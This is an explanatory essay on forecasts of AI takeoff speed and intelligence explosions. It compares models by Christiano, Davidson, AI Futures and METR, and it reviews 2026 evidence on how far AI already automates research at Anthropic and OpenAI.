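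Christiano gave a test for this. In a continuous takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (At growth of about 3% a year, a doubling takes over twenty years.) Here are two invented economies:

| Year | Growth of economy A | Growth of economy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 45% | 30% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

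Economy A more than doubles over the first four years, so it passes. Economy B grows by only 52% before its one-year doubling, so it fails, although its growth also picked up before the end.

All three people think machines could eventually make growth much faster. They disagree about whether weaker AI will already have sped things up before stronger AI arrives. Suppose a new AI makes research ten times as fast as people could alone. If last year's AI already made it six times as fast, the new one adds only about two-thirds more speed, and a rival with last year's AI isn't hopelessly behind. If last year's AI made no difference, the whole tenfold jump comes at once, and only one company has it.

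Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for a jump is human evolution. Our brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet we developed science and chimpanzees didn't. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for anything like scientific ability, so a small change could improve that ability enormously. AI companies, by contrast, search for abilities that would make their systems more useful, and have good reason to use even weak versions of them.

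AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, which is evidence that AI contributes to its own development before it can do all of the work. A jump could still come later, for instance when AI becomes better than people at deciding what to research.

A drawback of Christiano's test is that it measures the whole economy. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies keep it, AI research could speed up gradually inside a few of them while world output grows as usual. Most later models therefore describe AI research directly.

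### A date is not a gap

A forecaster can correctly predict when AI reaches one threshold but misjudge how long it takes to reach the next. Many models measure progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose automating all work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth of it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap is four years. If both thresholds turn out to need a thousandth of the effective compute expected, both dates move three years closer, but the gap is still four years. If effective compute grows a hundredfold a year instead, the gap shrinks to two years.

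Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model works much like this. It starts by using the human brain to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do everything people do. It then splits research on software and chips into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute rises. Each automated task speeds up research, so weaker AI makes stronger AI arrive sooner, as Christiano expects.

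According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI in Davidson's model takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year. People had called this a "slow" takeoff, and Astral Codex Ten compares it to skiing down Everest, which is a continuous descent that you still wouldn't want to make.

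The model's original date for AI that can do everything was 2040. AI Futures reports that with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson assumed. The original date was therefore probably about a decade too late. Faster growth should also shorten the three-year gap, but nobody can check the gap until AI has crossed it.

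Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) measures time from the point when AI fully automates AI research, and gives no calendar dates. The main inputs are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research effort (r), and the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The spread is wide, as one would expect when the plausible values of r lie on both sides of 1.

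### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a single year, 2027. The group thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later because the distribution had a long tail. Readers often took 2027 itself as the forecast.

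The forecast behind the scenario used guesses about how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed up research at each milestone. Suppose people alone would need ten years, and AI makes research five times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each equal amount of work, the ten years of work take about one year. In the model, which assumed no new chips, each doubling of research speed took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before.

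Its companion model, which forecasts dates, had a more basic fault. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Correcting these two problems made the forecast date for full coding automation about two years later. Expecting slower growth in staff and chips added about another year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need.

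The result was the AI Futures Model, which AI Futures released in December 2025. It has three stages:

- **Coding.** METR's time horizon, computing power and staff all grow, and AI does a rising share of the coding, until the Automated Coder arrives.
- **Research taste.** AI's taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it starts and if chips for experiments don't hold the project back too much.
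- **Explosion.** AI does all the research and improves towards the limits of intelligence.

The last stage depends mostly on research taste, because coding gains matter less once a shortage of chips limits experiments. If the project got no new chips and no better at coding, an AI with better taste would still get more from each experiment, which would help it improve its taste again, but each improvement would take more research than the last. In this scenario, forecaster Eli Lifland's median estimates imply that the growing difficulty outweighs the gains from better taste, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the first four take 32 months in total, compared with 15 months at the pace of the *AI 2027* takeoff model.

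In 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model. The full model also accounts for new chips, which help even if taste alone can't sustain an acceleration. With Lifland's inputs, it gives a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

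The evidence for these figures is thin. The estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves is based on how quickly AI systems passed through the human range on other measures, and taste might behave differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He thinks how to model takeoff is currently more uncertain than the value of any one input.

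In the model, the gaps between thresholds tend to be shorter when AI automates coding earlier, because the same inputs make AI more helpful both before and after that point. Among the simulations in which AI automates coding in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the *AI 2027* model's central case. Kokotajlo isn't sure about this link, because if automation comes late, the world will have built up a huge stock of chips by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

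### One parameter and twenty-one years

In February 2026, METR published a simpler model by Thomas Kwa as a reply to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Kwa found that changing one of them could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder to reach than the last.

Small changes in doubling time can shift the forecast by years. Suppose an AI needs 15 more doublings of its time horizon before it can do all the coding, and the next one takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, it needs five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it needs 32 months, and if each takes 10% more, it needs over ten years. A few years of data can hardly distinguish these cases. Kokotajlo has a reason to prefer shortening doublings, because an AI that beats people at coding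 tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. When Kokotajlo tried a steady exponential with the other inputs unchanged, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later.

Kwa's criticism applies only to the date when the Automated Coder arrives. In the AI Futures Model, the time horizon stops mattering after that, and research taste and efficiency drive progress. Someone could accept the criticism in full and still expect a takeoff of a few months.

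Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. Software efficiency S grows according to

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

This is Charles Jones's equation with computing power C added and human labour L concentrated on 1 − f, the share of tasks that AI can't do yet. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing help. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f, the share of tasks that AI can do, rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve.

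We can estimate how far apart the thresholds are from the curve, in which the ratio of automated to human tasks, f / (1 − f), rises as a power of effective compute. That ratio has to grow elevenfold, from 9 to 99, to get from 90% automation to 99%. Within Kwa's range for the exponent, this takes between about 36 and 24,000 times as much effective compute. Kwa starts with software improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, which together increase effective compute 13-fold a year. At that steady pace, getting from 90% to 99% would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years, and getting from 99% to 99.9% would take nearly as long again. In the full simulation, faster software progress from automation shortens these gaps, while slower growth in computing power after 2029 lengthens them.

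In Kwa's model, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as at the start, even without full automation or superhuman taste. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. In this model, they arrive after 2036 only if new ideas rapidly become harder to find and automation is also slow. Kwa says the model doesn't estimate how long it takes to get from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence.

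Here are the models side by side:

| Model | Main inputs | Mechanism | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute needed to match people; growth in spending | AI takes over software and chip research task by task | AI that can do everything: 2040 | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of jobs |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Initial speed-up, r, distance to limits | Better software adds AI researchers on fixed chips | None | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in one |
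| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Time people would need; AI speed-up at each milestone | The speed-up grows from one milestone to the next | Takeoff during 2027 in the scenario | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time horizon, chips, staff, research taste | Coding, then taste | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | 26% chance of under a year from there to superintelligence (Lifland's inputs) |
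| METR, February 2026 | Chips, staff, share of tasks automated | People concentrate on fewer tasks | 99% automation: 2032 | Leaves out the time to superintelligence |

### What changed during 2026

The AI Futures forecasters revised their dates several times in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's newer measurements suggested that the time horizon was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the two had assumed. After seeing how good Claude Opus 4.6 was, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliable time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

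The update also tracked a later milestone, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median date moved earlier by about a year and a half too, so the forecasters expected the whole sequence to happen sooner but take about as long.

In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) agreed that the shape of the time-horizon curve is too disputed. They went further by putting most weight instead on the uplift AI gives programmers, a measure Kwa had recommended in February.

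The simple version of the calculation uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI made coding twice as fast, the extra speed (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to coding 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.04 times as fast, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months. The starting point is hard to measure, but an error in it changes the forecast less than an error in the shape of the time-horizon curve would.

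Estimates based on time horizons, uplift and AI company revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that fit their existing views.

The August update moved the dates slightly earlier but made the takeoff slightly slower. The model now included the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also personally allowed for unforeseen delays by setting a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of the simulations.

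METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

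All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which AI makes human researchers obsolete, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts are consistent only if the time between the two milestones is likely to be short, probably months.

Part of the case rests on simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how one treats uncertainty in the inputs. Anthropic's published figures on the automation of its own work point to late 2027, and staff estimates of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only the simulations in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a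 speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because the growth between May and November was then less steep.

The February 2027 estimate deserves less trust than the simple extrapolations, because it relies on a model under which what was observed had less than a 4% chance. The world may be in one of the model's unusual futures, but the model may also be wrong, in which case those futures aren't a good guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model and reached no firm conclusion. They also wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors.

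A simpler reason for caution is that the group's forecasts have moved by several years in either direction within twenty months, so they can't be accurate to within one year. In April 2025, its models put the median for full coding automation in 2027 or 2028. The median moved to the early 2030s in December and closer again in 2026, and the next milestone is now forecast for 2027. Each revision had decent reasons behind it.

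### What forecasters and researchers expect

The dates people give in surveys also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that AI Futures cites, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The two answers are 69 years apart, although the questions describe nearly the same event.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked more narrowly how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. Eight specialists in AI forecasting gave this threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%. Ten *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting many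 kinds of events, gave it 8%.

Answers to this question depend on when AI reaches the first threshold as well as on how long it then takes to reach the next. Someone who was sure that automation would triple the pace of progress, but only in 2031, should have answered 0%. To separate the two factors, the study asked people to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%. Much of the original disagreement was apparently about how soon AI would be able to do such projects.

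Participants were asked to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. There were only 18 participants, so the exact numbers aren't reliable.

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave reasons instead of probabilities. Most described AI getting very good at coding and then taking over more of the research. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. This is roughly the distinction between the first two stages of the AI Futures Model. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned limits on data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics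 more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome.

Company researchers may be better placed to know, because they see the newest systems and several had watched past objections fail one after another. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a process leading to "exponential growth", which doesn't require the growth rate to rise, so the participants may have agreed on less than it seems.

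Recent experience slightly favours the insiders. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated AI the most, specialists underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. However, these forecasts were about what AI could do by a certain date, and nobody has a track record of predicting the time from automated research to superintelligence.

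Forecasts still differ widely in late 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. This is compatible with the 2018 essay, since a continuous curve can still be very steep.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of chess software and now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), in which Erdil put the chance of a software explosion over the next three years at 10–20%. Erdil means something like ten years of progress in six months, from a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, and doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect it. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and thinks AI research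 is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

The chance of an explosion is the chance that AI automates research in time multiplied by the chance that an explosion follows. Someone who gives automation 80% and an explosion 70% gets 56%. Lowering the second figure to 20% gives 16%, as does giving automation 20% and an explosion 80%. Erdil thinks the main disagreement is about whether an explosion would follow. That also affects dates, because without an explosion the last stretch before full automation has to wait for more chips and data. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

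## How much AI research does AI do now, and is it enough?

Whether automating AI research leads to an explosion depends on how much each better AI speeds up development of the next, and AI companies already have some experience of this. They publish figures on code, tasks, computing and staff opinion, and independent researchers have run a few experiments. None of this measures research output directly, and code, which is the easiest to count, is the furthest from finished research.

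### Code

Claude wrote only a few percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. That figure is conservative, because Anthropic couldn't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools, not people. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, Anthropic said Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September.

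A share above 90% can't rise much further, so further change will mostly show up in the volume of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing gives a figure of over 45 times for the third quarter. The two figures may cover different kinds of code, and a more than fivefold rise in code in one quarter is not good evidence of a fivefold rise in research.

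Some of the new code does jobs that people used to leave undone. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Presumably Anthropic would never have given an engineer that long for this, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time. In an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

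### Who leads the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to measure how much AI contributes to research beyond writing code for experiments. The company divided its research and development into 378 categories of task, had its own models rate how far Claude led the work in each, and weighted the categories by staff time. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes on its own with only high-level human supervision.

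If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, researchers would finish the work about 1.35 times as fast, by the same formula that gives a tenfold speedup at 90%. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

The 26% also depends on how Anthropic weights the categories. If it weights each one by the time staff spend on it now, a category's weight shrinks as Claude takes over the work, and the 26% is too low. Staff time is also a poor guide to importance, since deciding which model to train next may take a few meetings but determine what everyone else does for months. The estimate also relies on the judgment of Anthropic's own models, which may be biased, though a bias that stayed the same all year would distort the trend less than the level.

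OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, does not give a comparable share. It reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher now uses over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth by usage use over $7,000.

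Agent-workdays measure running time, so they don't show that AI does three-quarters of the research at OpenAI. Ten agents that spend a day failing to fix the same bug count as ten workdays. Over the six months to July, agents also needed human help at least once in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also sorted the text that its agents produce by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing much more of every type of work, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because a plan can be so short that planning would be a small fraction of the text even if AI did all of it. But OpenAI says separately that people still set research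 priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Choosing what to try

AI is already very good at reaching a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The absolute numbers depend on how slow the original code is, so the comparison with people is the useful part.)

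Claude has also run an open-ended research project on whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored solutions by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

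To test judgment more directly, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which was told how the session ended, then compared that step with the researcher's. The judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

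Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so this doesn't mean that Claude had better judgment than they did. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models won about 20% of the time. If research consisted of equal numbers of both kinds of moment, Mythos Preview would win roughly 42% of the time. The improvement in the win rate over five months is better evidence than the win rate itself.

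*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far on AI's research judgment, because it separated choosing experiments from carrying them out. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, people or AI models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, AI would have matched the best experts less than four months before reaching 2.3 times their efficiency.

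This result matters for the argument about chips because, on tasks like these, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is worth as much as having 2.3 times the experimental computing power. It also matters for the AI Futures Model, in which the speed of takeoff depends largely on research taste. But eight tasks is a small sample, and someone had already decided that these problems were worth solving. AI's research ability is also still uneven. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

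### How much faster do people work?

*Uplift*, the factor by which AI raises someone's output, combines all of these abilities into one number. The best way to measure it would be an experiment in which people may use AI only on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks.

METR ran a trial between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the AI systems in the trial were several generations behind today's, but the difference between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is a good reason to be careful with surveys.

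METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it cut task time by 4%, and the interval again included zero. In February 2026, METR (2026) said it didn't trust these results because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

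Some developers refused to take part in the trial. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on eight of them and eight hours on the other two, so it saves 24% of the time overall. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Paying developers $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

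METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound. It also thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much faster. The most enthusiastic AI users are the hardest to recruit, and they are also the most similar to staff at AI companies.

The remaining evidence is people's own estimates. In a May 2026 METR survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In the earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported a 50% boost. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about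 the question and developers are known to overestimate such gains.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold productivity figure and disputes what Anthropic inferred from it. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would require about a 40-fold productivity uplift, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research guesses that speeding up researchers about fivefold would be enough. If so, a real fourfold uplift would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace.

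### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026) estimated uplift at Anthropic from its code figures rather than from people's reports of their own productivity. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI speeds up only the coding, and research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much output.

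The square root is a special case in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is 1. In general, if AI makes an hour of coding s times as productive, uplift U and the increase in code M are

U = [½·s^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = s^σ · U^(1−σ)

Nobody knows the value of σ, but Kwa found that it hardly matters when M is 8. The table shows this result and the same calculation for the 45-fold rise in Anthropic's later filing.

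| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift at 8 times the code | Uplift at 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | 12 |

When σ is low, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on other work, so AI would have to speed up coding enormously for them to produce eight times the code. When σ is high, they spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. These two effects happen to cancel almost exactly for an eightfold increase in code, but not for a 45-fold increase, where the same method gives estimates from about 4 to 12. Anthropic's newer figure is therefore much less informative about research than the old one, even if each line of code is as useful as before.

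That last condition is doubtful for both figures. AI tends to write longer code than people do. Ten developers in METR's first trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. If Claude needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and uplift falls to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush also suspects that about half the new code has very little value. If he is right and AI's code is 1.5 times as long, uplift is about 1.6.

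Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the rise in code per person, which went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

The worry that people don't divide their time sensibly is harder to answer. The model assumes that researchers spend time on code only as long as it helps research more than anything else they could do, but they may also write more code because writing it with AI is fun. But the model also assumes that AI doesn't help at all with reading, planning or analysis, which makes its estimate too low. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, probably above 2, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

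AI speeds up research less than it speeds up researchers, because experiments also need chips. Kwa assumes that research output rises with labour to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 then makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5. By this rule, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would have more than doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. But in August the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Kwa's lower estimate fits that statement better than the staff survey.

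### Is the feedback strong enough?

An uplift of 2.5 or even 4 is large, but self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much *more* uplift each improvement in AI brings. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is r. The other two factors cover the rest of the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI adds to the research effort.

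Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For growth to accelerate, the remaining factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. At 15%, the 4.5 points gained by doubling efficiency also double research effort, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at a steady percentage while ideas get harder to find.

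Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift went from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, it grew by about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors just under 0.6. For the product to reach 1, uplift would have had to grow by 15% per point, to ten times or more.

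The 9% is a rough figure, and most of the obvious corrections lower it. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and with Kwa's 2.5 the response falls to about 6% per point. Both the fourfold gain and Kwa's 2.5 describe people's productivity, but research effort also includes computing power, which AI doesn't multiply. The 16 points and the fourfold gain also belong to different models, since staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. However, if developers started out 19% slower with AI, as in METR's first trial, the response rises to nearly 10%.

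Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate this factor without surveying anyone about productivity. Data on the trade-off between better models and more computing suggest that a gain of one ECI point is about as useful as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. If companies spend their money efficiently, research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers. For research effort to rise by 15%, that share would have to be at least half if the 30% estimate is right, and practically the whole budget if the 15% estimate is right. Companies don't publish the share, but OpenAI's was very small until recently, so this method also puts the response below the threshold. However, the trade-off data come from 2023 and combine separate studies of different tasks.

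The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table holds the other inputs fixed, with research effort tripling each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Response needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
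| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, 9% is already enough. But tenfold growth doesn't fit well with the response of 6.5. Together they imply that algorithms alone should add 15 ECI points a year, but Anthropic took more than a year to gain 16, even with bigger training runs. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold recently, because companies now run so many coding agents. That would lower the return and raise the threshold.

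The 6.5 is the best measured of the three factors. It comes from comparing the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of computing, on the assumption that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as extra computing. If much of the benefit of better algorithms appears only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a company with a fixed stock of chips would gain fewer points from the same algorithms. If it gained half as many, the threshold would be about 31% per point.

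So the feedback loop was probably too weak to sustain an acceleration over the period the 9% covers. Chan and colleagues agree, and add that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold, but they rely on this calculation, so they don't independently support it.

### Why the response may be rising

The 9% is an average over all 16 points. If uplift was 1.5 halfway through, the figure from Anthropic's earlier staff survey, then each of the first eight points raised it by 5% and each of the last eight by 13%. Placing the 1.5 at the halfway point is a guess, but if AI was of little use at first and very useful later, the recent increase per point is above the average. Cunningham and colleagues expect this too, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 plainly did more for research than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

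The 9% estimate is also out of date, because it doesn't include changes since Anthropic surveyed its staff in March 2026. Claude led about 1% of the company's research and development then, and 26% by August. If *TasteVal* is right about the trend, AI's efficiency at choosing experiments has also roughly quadrupled since the spring.

But the response could also fall again. When a model helps with more of the work, making that help even faster adds less. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI agents working alone on algorithms often find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down.

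An AI company could measure the current response fairly cheaply by giving randomly chosen teams a new model a month before the others and comparing how much research they produce. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that spoiled METR's second trial. The company would need many teams to detect a 15% difference, and a way to judge research output that doesn't just count code or experiments. But the condition only requires comparing one model with the next, and most of the uncertainty about the research response comes from comparing AI with no AI.

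### Has AI crossed over?

Whether AI already contributes most of the effort that improves it depends on how effort is measured. AI began writing more than half of Anthropic's code some time ago, and agents at OpenAI run for three times as long as people work. But the measure closest to Bostrom's idea of crossover is the share of research and development that AI leads. Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's in August 2026, and people at both companies still chose the direction. On this evidence, Anthropic hadn't reached crossover by then. A straight line through Claude's shares for February and August reaches 50% in February 2027, though two points are a weak basis for a forecast.

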